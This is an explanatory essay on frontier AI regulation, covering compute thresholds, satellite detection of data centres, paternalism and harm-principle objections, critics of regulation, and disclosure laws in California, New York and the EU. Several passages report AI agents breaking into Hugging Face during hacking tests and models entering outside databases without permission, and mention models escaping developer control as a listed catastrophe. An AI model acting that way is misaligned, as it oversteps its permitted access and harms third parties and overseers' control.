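# Governing advanced AI without heavy state intrusion

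## How advanced AI is built and what governments can see of it

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposals that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers. Its supporters want governments to know who is building such models, at what scale and with what safeguards, early enough to prevent a disaster. Critics reply that a state able to find this out would become a nanny state, which manages its citizens' choices for them, or a surveillance state, which watches what they do. Who is right depends partly on what a government has to look at to tell that someone is training a powerful model.

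### From chips to a finished model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures, written as source code, that turn the data into a working system. Compute is processing power, which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Data and code cost almost nothing to copy, and a copy leaves no trace that an official could find. But chips are physical goods, and thousands of them in one place use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat.

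Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights, which determine what output the model gives for any input. During training, chips process an enormous amount of data while an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model slightly better at a task such as predicting the next word. Developers then train the model further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model. Running it to answer requests is called inference.

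The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when nobody yet knows how capable the model will be. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or a size of chip cluster, above which a legal duty begins. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes two such thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No run had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when the paper was written. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the compute used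 to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 21,000 Nvidia H100s running around the clock for three months. The H100 is a common AI chip, and analysts state the capacity of other chips in "H100-equivalents". It performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. The estimate assumes that the chips achieve 30 per cent of that in a real run, which would then take about 1.7 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. At that price the chips alone would cost around $650 million, though a developer can rent them for less.

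The cost of computing limits how many companies can develop advanced AI. A data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion up front. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

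The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. A regulator who wants to know what a cluster is doing may therefore have to ask both the company that owns the building and the company that knows what the chips are for. Epoch AI believes most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, so a rule that covers every large cluster also applies to many firms that train nothing of concern.

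### What shows from outside

Epoch AI, a private group with no legal powers, compiles a public database of AI data centres that shows what outsiders can learn. According to its *Methodology*, analysts look in satellite images for a combination of features that warehouses lack: rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. They then search local permit files. Diesel generators pollute, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner.

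The analysts estimate the number of chips from a site's cooling equipment. They use the number and diameter of the fans to work out how much heat the site can remove, then how much power the computers draw, and then roughly how many chips there are, given what the owner is likely to have bought. They counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Where they had another figure for comparison, their model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of it, although they had tuned the model on those same figures. The model also gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

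404 Media reported that in November 2025 the database covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. By December 2026 Epoch put its coverage at 46 per cent, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Chip sales can also be used to estimate compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch used financial reports and analysts' estimates to calculate a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A government could also use customs records, grid data and its power to demand answers.

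Smaller sites are easier to miss. Epoch says that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute that it has not found. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts for an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or a little over one kilowatt each. At that rate, the 21,000 chips calculated earlier for a three-month run at the 2023 American threshold would need about 23 megawatts, so a developer could carry out the run in a building that a diligent outsider would miss. A run the size of Grok 4's over the same period would need about 115 megawatts. Chips can also be diverted after they are sold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped to provide restricted chips to China.

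### What stays inside

Satellite images show how much computing a site could do, but little about how it is used. Even with a perfect analysis of a building, Epoch sometimes cannot tell who uses it, because rental deals are often secret. The company that operates the data centre knows somewhat more, including how many chips a customer uses, of what type, when, and with how much internet traffic. Heim and colleagues point out that this can be enough to tell training from inference, because a cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, while one used for training typically reads data stored on site.

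Governments cannot see a company's source code, its training data, the results of its internal safety tests, the models it uses only in-house, or how it divides its compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released took much of the rest. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Denain and Wu could calculate these figures only because both companies had gone public and disclosed their spending. A large run is hard to distinguish from a company's other computing, since the 21,000 chips in the example above amount to about 1 per cent of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

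Access to a model's weights would also not show a government whether the model is dangerous. A frontier model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody, including the developer, can read from them with any certainty why the model made a choice or how it would act in a new situation. The government needs the results of tests on the model, which the developer usually has first, and counting chips can help officials work out which developers to ask.

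### The dilemma

Much of the quarrel over AI and liberty comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. Some AI development could do harm that no later remedy repairs.
2. Preventing that harm requires the state to know who is building what.
3. The state cannot have that knowledge without broad surveillance or control.
4. Such surveillance or control is itself a grave danger to liberty.

If all four hold, a government can guard against the harm only by endangering liberty. Avoiding this dilemma requires rejecting at least one of them.

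In support of the first premise, Scher and colleagues argue that AI systems could become able to disempower humanity permanently, leaving nobody able to correct the mistake. Heim and colleagues argue more modestly that some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Critics could reject the premise by arguing that such harms are too speculative to act on, or that societies would recover from them as they have from other disasters.

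The second premise conflicts with how regulators usually work, since they mostly penalize wrongdoing after it happens. Heim and colleagues think penalties after the fact are likely the right approach to many of AI's problems, particularly misuse. Someone who rejects the premise could extend that approach to the worst cases, relying on liability, private auditors and stronger defences instead of the government's own knowledge. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter harm when the damage would exceed everything the defendant owns.

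The physical facts put the third premise under the most strain. One may reject it on the ground that the government need only watch a few chip factories, data centres and very large customers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post of July 2026, makes this argument and compares chips with controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers register with the government and submit to inspection without turning the country into a surveillance state. The comparison supports the argument less than the post suggests, since by the post's own account pharmacies also enter each sale to a customer in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. No such record of private individuals seems necessary today for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and are sold mostly to corporations, but that may change. In Astral Codex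 Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the same blogger, who favours a joint American and Chinese slowdown, acknowledges that chips and algorithms keep improving, and that stopping this entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions".

Supporters of monitoring often grant the fourth premise in part. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its latest models from users. The case involved no new surveillance, and informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. One may reject the premise by arguing that narrow statutes, courts and legislatures can keep such powers within bounds.

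### Two proposals and five degrees of intrusion

Two far-reaching proposals recur throughout the debate. The AI Futures Project published the first, *AI 2040* (also called Plan A), in July 2026 as a recommended scenario, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, move existing chips into data centres that each side can audit, and raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities so that superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The second proposal is a halt, set out in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published in November 2025. A coalition led by the same two countries would prohibit large training runs, monitor chips and restrict research until developers could build superintelligence safely, which may take decades.

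Both proposals combine measures that intrude on people's affairs to widely varying degrees. The table orders such measures by how intrusive they are. Its examples from Plan A are based on the account in Astral Codex Ten.

| Degree | Example | What the state learns | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published disclosure | California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks | What a developer says about its own precautions | A handful of developers |
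| Reports and registration | Plan A: chip factories, chip buyers and data centres register | Who holds how many chips, and where; the size of training runs | Chipmakers, cloud companies and their largest customers |
| Inspection | Plan A: inspectors visit factories and data centres | Whether the reports are true, and possibly trade secrets | The same firms and their staff |
| Devices that observe or halt chips | Plan A: controls through which either country can stop the chips | What kind of work the chips do; the state also gains a power to stop it | The same firms, and everyone whose work runs on those chips |
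| Limits on research and personal hardware | Draft agreement: bans on some AI research, and on more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | What individual researchers work on; who owns powerful machines | Researchers, small laboratories and, at the extreme, buyers of ordinary computers |

American law so far falls mostly in the upper rows of the table. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and that one of them would require a licence before any release. The table does not measure the power to forbid that licensing gives officials, who may be able to stop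 a company while knowing very little about it.

Even people who want AI development to slow down disagree about the last row. In an online discussion the AI Futures Project opened on its plan, one critic called for penalties on researchers who spread new findings, because a sufficiently efficient algorithm might make chip controls useless. A co-author of the plan replied that such limits on speech would probably damage the public's ability to judge the risks of AI, but he was open to them if there was political will and someone found a way to reduce the harm.

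## What people mean by a nanny state, and which objections apply to AI rules

People who call AI regulation "nanny state" policy may mean that officials are protecting adults from their own choices. They may also mean that officials are spying on people, that nobody can check what officials do, or that officials know too little to give useful orders. These complaints should be considered separately because they call for different remedies. For example, requiring a warrant for each inspection limits arbitrary inspections but doesn't improve officials' knowledge of AI.

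### Where the phrase comes from

Word Histories' *‘nanny state’* (2020) traces the phrase to the American journalist Dorothy Thompson, who suggested in June 1952 that the British, having played governess to their empire, were turning Britain itself into a "Nanny-state". Iain Macleod, a Conservative politician who edited The Spectator, seems to have coined it again independently. People often date his coinage to 3 December 1965, but he had used the phrase on 12 February that year, the date The Spectator's *If curiosity doesn’t kill the cat, what does?* (2020) also gives.

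Within ten months, Macleod used "nanny state" for two different objections. In February he attacked a ban on cigarette advertising on commercial television. He found the proof that heavy smoking causes lung cancer "overwhelming", but thought individuals should decide whether to smoke once ministers had made the risk known. In December he attacked a plan for a 70 mph speed limit on motorways, arguing that it was unenforceable and that the minister did not know how fast modern cars could safely go. He could not base this objection on a driver's right to risk his own life, because a speeding driver can kill other people.

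Businesses used the phrase too. According to SourceWatch's *Nanny state*, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds complained in 1997 of a nanny state that decides what is good for its "sheep-like citizens". InSight+ (2013), an Australian medical newsletter, compared the phrase to a gag motion that stifles debate about preventive health. People with a commercial interest have often used the label, but the objections behind it may still be valid.

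### Paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin offers a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

Dworkin asks whether "only" in the third condition is too strong, since legislators often have several reasons for a law. A practical test for an AI rule is whether officials would still have enough reason for it if they ignored the welfare of the people it protects from their own choices.

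A paternalistic law may restrict one group to protect another. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, and his example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who would have accepted the risk. He also distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist will stop people only to make sure they are acting voluntarily and know what they are doing, while a hard paternalist will sometimes stop them even when both are true.

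### Harm to others, and the risk of it

The usual alternative to paternalism is the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that the state may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Most of the AI development that worries people has not harmed anyone yet, so whether the principle permits regulating it depends largely on whether a risk of harm is enough. Mill thought it was when there was "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public. He did not extend this to "merely contingent" injury, where someone breaks no specific duty to the public and does no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person. Training a frontier model could harm the public at large, but it is hard to classify because experts disagree about how definite the risk is.

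Philosophers also disagree about whether a risk is itself a harm. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. She pulls the trigger once, the gun doesn't fire, and she never plays again. On a standard account, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, and the housemate seems no worse off if she never finds out. Bowen concludes that imposing a risk is rarely or never a harm in itself, although it plainly matters morally. If the state may restrict only harmful conduct, it is then hard to explain why the state may stop the woman from playing.

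*J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* describes two readings of Mill. On the first, the state may interfere only with conduct that causes harm or belongs to a type that tends to cause it. On the second, the state may also interfere with harmless conduct if doing so prevents harm. The difference matters for inspecting AI training because most runs will presumably be harmless, and an inspector cannot tell which ones are without looking. Under the first reading, a supporter of inspections must show that frontier training is a dangerous type of activity. Under the second, the supporter need only show that inspecting every large run would prevent the rare disaster.

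Mill's own examples about information support the second reading. He would compel people to testify in court even if they had done nothing wrong, and a duty to report a large training run is similar. The comparison is imperfect because a witness answers questions about one case in front of a judge, whereas a developer would have to report before anyone suspected anything.

Mill also saw how easily a government could abuse a power to prevent harm, since almost any freedom makes some crime easier. The problem is worse for AI because the possible harm is so large. A one-in-a-million chance that a training run kills all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A one-in-a-billion chance still amounts to eight, and nobody can estimate the probability that precisely. Multiplying a guessed probability by the world's population can therefore justify almost any restriction. In *The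 harm principle*, Holtug (2002) raises the related problem that the principle hardly protects liberty if every negative effect on a person counts as harm. Supporters of an AI rule should have to explain how the harm would come about and why a milder rule would not prevent it.

Mill preferred mild measures for poisons, which people could use for murder but also for useful purposes. He thought the state could require a warning label, because any buyer would want to know that a drug is poisonous. But it should not require a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make the drug expensive and sometimes impossible to get. The state could also require sellers to record the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Mill thought this register would barely hinder honest buyers but make it much harder to misuse poison undetected. A know-your-customer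 rule for AI chips works in much the same way, and if it covers only large clusters, it affects far fewer private individuals than Mill's register would have.

### Three more objections

Mill's register satisfies his principle, yet many people would dislike having their names in it. The surveillance objection is that watching people harms them even if the watcher never acts on what he learns. They lose control over who knows their affairs. They may also give up lawful activities, such as reading about a disease or criticising a minister, because someone might be recording what they do, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

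Another objection is to the power officials hold over people, even if they may never use it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has arbitrary power over you. The traditional example is a slave with a kindly master who may never interfere. The slave still has to keep him in a good mood and is not free. For Pettit, a law need not dominate the people it binds if it tracks their interests and they can contest it. Companies can also have arbitrary power over the public, so the objection does not always favour a smaller state.

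The knowledge objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows about particular places, customers or machines. Prices let them adjust to one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it, and a central planner has no good substitute. Mill had similarly argued that outsiders who overrule a person's choices in private life rely on general presumptions, while even "the most ordinary man or woman" knows far more about their own circumstances.

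### Five cases

The table shows how strongly each objection applies to five measures that governments might take.

| Measure | Paternalism | Surveillance | Arbitrary power | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barring adults from asking a chatbot for medical advice | Strong | Weak, unless officials check chats to enforce it | Weak, if a statute sets a clear rule | Strong: users know their own situation |
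| Inspecting a large training run | Very weak | Moderate: staff messages and trade secrets | Strong, if inspectors may pick their targets | Moderate: inspectors may not know what to look for |
| Reading users' chats | Strong only if the aim is to protect the user | Very strong | Strong | Strong: most alarms will be false |
| Licensing model releases | Depends on whom the licence protects | Weak | Very strong | Strong: officials must predict what a model will do |
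| Banning a line of research | Very weak | Strong: officials must watch researchers | Strong | Very strong |

The ban on medical advice is a clear case of impure paternalism, because it restricts the AI company in order to protect adults who have chosen to ask. A soft paternalist would accept a notice that the answers may be wrong, like the label on Mill's poison. A full ban is more like requiring a doctor's certificate to buy the poison, and it would do the most harm to people who cannot easily see a doctor.

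Inspecting a training run is hardly paternalistic. It fails Dworkin's third condition because officials inspect to protect people other than the developer. Mill did not treat rules about how producers work as a matter of individual liberty. He thought such rules could be bad policy, but that the threat to liberty came from measures that stop buyers from getting a product. By that standard, an inspection that leaves the model on the market does not infringe liberty, but refusing to let the model be sold may.

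But the other three objections still apply to the inspection. An inspector who asks for internal messages will learn what named employees think and say, and some employees may stop putting their worries in writing. If the law lets officials inspect any company as often as they like, they can use inspections to punish a firm whose owner has criticised the government, and other firms will notice. Inspectors may also lack the skill to recognise a dangerous run. The knowledge objection is weaker here than against central planning, though, because inspectors are trying to obtain knowledge that only the developer has, and they need not tell the company how to build anything.

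Reading users' chats is paternalistic when officials are looking for people who might hurt themselves, but not when they are looking for someone making a biological weapon, because then the aim is to protect others. Users lose their privacy either way, and most of the people flagged may be innocent. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, 100 of them are planning an attack, and a program detects 99 per cent of attackers but wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flagged user in a thousand would be an attacker.

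Requiring a licence to release a model involves little surveillance, because the developer can bring its test results to the regulator. The danger is the regulator's discretion to refuse. A company that needs next year's licence has reason to please the regulator, even one that has never turned anyone down. Congress could reduce that danger by writing specific grounds for refusal into the law and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. Officials would still have to predict how people will use a general-purpose model, and they would be blamed heavily for a disaster but get no credit for allowing useful products.

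A ban on a line of research faces the strongest objections overall, even though it is not paternalistic. Nobody knows beforehand what a research programme will find, and work on making models more capable may also show how to make them safer. To enforce the ban, the state would have to find out what scientists discuss and publish. Mill's harm principle might permit the ban if the danger were definite enough, but satisfying that principle would do less to justify this rule than it would to justify any of the others.

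### Who makes these arguments

The best-known liberal attack on frontier AI regulation is by Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard, of the research group fast.ai, wrote it in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences. The blog Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023) endorsed his argument as a set of "basic truths". It is mainly an argument about domination:

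1. A general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made incapable of misuse.
2. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT.
3. The few people with full access will then have far more power than everyone else.
4. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, others will steal models or train their own, and the imbalance may end in violence or subjugation.

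He adds that a board that decides who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world. He also thinks a limit on computing power would fail unless the state watched everyone's personal computer, though that depends on how cheaply people can train dangerous models. He would instead regulate how people use AI, hold them liable for harm, protect sensitive sites such as chemical laboratories, and require developers to disclose how they built their models. He therefore doesn't share the view that every disclosure rule is the start of a surveillance state.

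Some later events support him. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who wants AI development to slow down, wrote after the November 2026 elections that the Chinese government may well be stealing model weights from American companies. If so, restricting public access to the most capable models has not stopped a rival state from getting them.

But power has become concentrated without a licensing board. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, which he thought thousands of companies could afford. Buying the chips for a training run at the old American reporting threshold would now cost around $650 million. Howard himself lists causes of concentration unrelated to regulation, including Google's data, chips and data centres. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest risks come from the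 people who control a technology. That is a reason to limit what officials may do, but also to let outsiders find out what the companies are doing.

Later events have weakened two of Howard's other premises. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents took part. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but then his rules on use would have to apply inside the developer's offices, often before the public knows that a model exists.

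He also wrote that "we have time", citing an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1 per cent. The estimate has not been refuted, since 2043 is still far off. However, Wiblin points to growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. Governments have less reason to wait if they may have one year than if they almost certainly have twenty.

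In the worst cases, liability is the weakest part of Howard's alternative. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* explains that when someone dies, damages under tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) do not cover what the life was worth to the person who lost it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters deadly risks too little, and regulating those risks directly can make up for this. The argument concerns ordinary workplace and environmental hazards, but it is stronger for a disaster that might leave no one to sue.

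Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, relies more on the knowledge objection. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear, because rules based on worst-case guesses prevent benefits that nobody could have foreseen. He has applied the same reasoning to AI and warned that global controls on it could create serious dangers of their own.

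The best reply is that learning from mistakes works only if people survive them and can repair the damage. Hayek's argument also depends on prices, and the price of an AI service does not include the risk to people outside the sale. Thierer's case is strong against an agency that tells companies which models to build, but weaker against a duty to report safety tests, which gives officials some of the knowledge they lack.

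Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, makes the most sweeping argument. In interviews and lectures in 2024 and 2025, he said that fear of existential risks, including AI, could persuade people to accept a single world government, which he compares to the Antichrist of Christian prophecy. One of his examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for preventive policing. In secular terms, this is a claim about domination on a global scale, because no one could leave such a state and no rival would be left to restrain it.

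Thiel is right that a power created in an emergency can outlast it, and proposals for worldwide chip controls show that some people do want global control over AI. But he needs a reason to think that modest national rules lead to a world state. When Californian companies publish their safety frameworks, no one gains the power to govern the world. Refusing all modest rules might make extreme ones more likely. Wiblin expects that after a severe enough AI disaster, voters and politicians could come to see interference with AI companies as desirable in itself, and that many of the legislators writing the rules would know little about AI.

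### What pollsters have asked voters

Americans seem much less worried about safety rules than these critics are. Wiblin reports that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development, as do almost 80 per cent of Republicans. He also reports that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. He doesn't give the dates or wording of the questions.

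The first figure matches a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Eighty per cent of respondents chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, over developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. But the question combined safety with data security, so some who chose the rules may have wanted protection from the data collection that critics of surveillance fear.

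These results concern the pace of AI development and whether to keep rules that might slow it. None of them shows whether voters would let officials inspect a data centre, read chats or block a model. In a May 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned about how the government uses the data it collects about them, but the question did not mention AI.

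## Transparency: what developers must disclose, and to whom

A government can learn a good deal about AI by requiring developers to disclose what they already know. Officials do not have to enter a building or read anyone's messages, and developers still decide what to build. But a disclosure requirement can strengthen the state or restrain it, depending on who receives the information.

### Three audiences

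A developer can publish information, send it to a regulator in confidence, or show it to outsiders it chooses, such as a testing organisation. Publication lets academics and rival companies look for mistakes in a safety report, and lets voters later find out what the government knew when it acted or failed to act. A confidential report lets a company be frank about weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but nobody else can tell whether officials ignored a warning or used what they learned to pressure the company.

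Disclosure to chosen outsiders adds little to the power of the state, but it leaves the company in control of what it reveals. METR found this when it assessed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to tie every question to a specific danger, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything they wanted before publication. A friend of one METR evaluator compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking whether the owner knows of any unlocked doors.

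### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Companies publish information about their models, and whistleblowers, outside testers and incident reports give others some means of checking it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the state chose disclosure over restrictions on model capabilities.

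California's law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the heavier duties fall only on large developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new model it releases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card, the document that leading companies already publish with a new model, satisfies this duty if it has the required contents, so the law mostly requires those companies to do what they already do. Developers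 may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, large developers send it a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in models they use in-house. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The blog post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* points out that the public cannot obtain these reports through freedom-of-information requests. The office instead writes an anonymised summary each year for the governor and legislature.

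According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of the few ways listed in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control.

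The Assembly's analysis also stresses that SB 53 sets no standards for the precautions developers take. A developer has to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, and can then face penalties for breaking its own promises. This keeps officials from dictating methods they may not understand, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, equal to about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

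Employees who report dangers may therefore matter more than fines. SB 53 forbids retaliation against them, lets them sue, and makes large developers provide an anonymous channel for warnings. Once an employee shows that the company retaliated, the company must prove it had independent and legitimate reasons for what it did. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a hidden incident may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

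Several organisations that usually oppose regulation favour this design. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, prefers it to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. AEI, a free-market think tank, considers compulsory transparency the right first step because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

### New York and the European Union

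New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. It resembles the Californian law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with a new state office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that companies write and publish, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws already passed.

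Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the developer of any general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training data, keep technical documentation ready for regulators, and give part of that documentation to companies that build products on the model. Developers of the most powerful models, normally those above the Act's compute threshold, must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for these reports.

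| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| What the public can read | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Much the same | Summary of training data |
| What only officials receive | Incident reports; summaries of risks from in-house use | Incident reports; registration details | Technical documentation, risk assessments and incident reports |
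| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

European officials can therefore learn more than Californian ones, but the European public has a right to rather less safety information than Californians do. The European Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, which goes beyond disclosure. In America, the more obvious legal risk is that a developer will challenge a duty to publish as compelled speech.

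### The first year in California

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine how California should carry out SB 53 a year after its passage. They think lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may let people get hurt. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers lack. Over that year, some hypothetical dangers became real: models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

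Singer and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step, but much of it is still unsettled. California has yet to decide which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also needs more capable evaluators and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The contributors know the subject firsthand, and some now have a stake in it. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

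The number of incidents developers reported in 2026 is not public. The law does not call for the first anonymised summary until 2027. Citizens have learned about the year's worst incidents largely from victims, outside investigators and the companies' own announcements.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, relying on laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports his claim that the true extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency". OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened. If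 Bonta is right, he still lacked the most important facts after more than ten months of compulsory disclosure.

One reason may be that nobody routinely checks what developers write. Before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which discourages lying. But a company can also be wrong about its own models, or describe them too vaguely for anyone to prove a falsehood.

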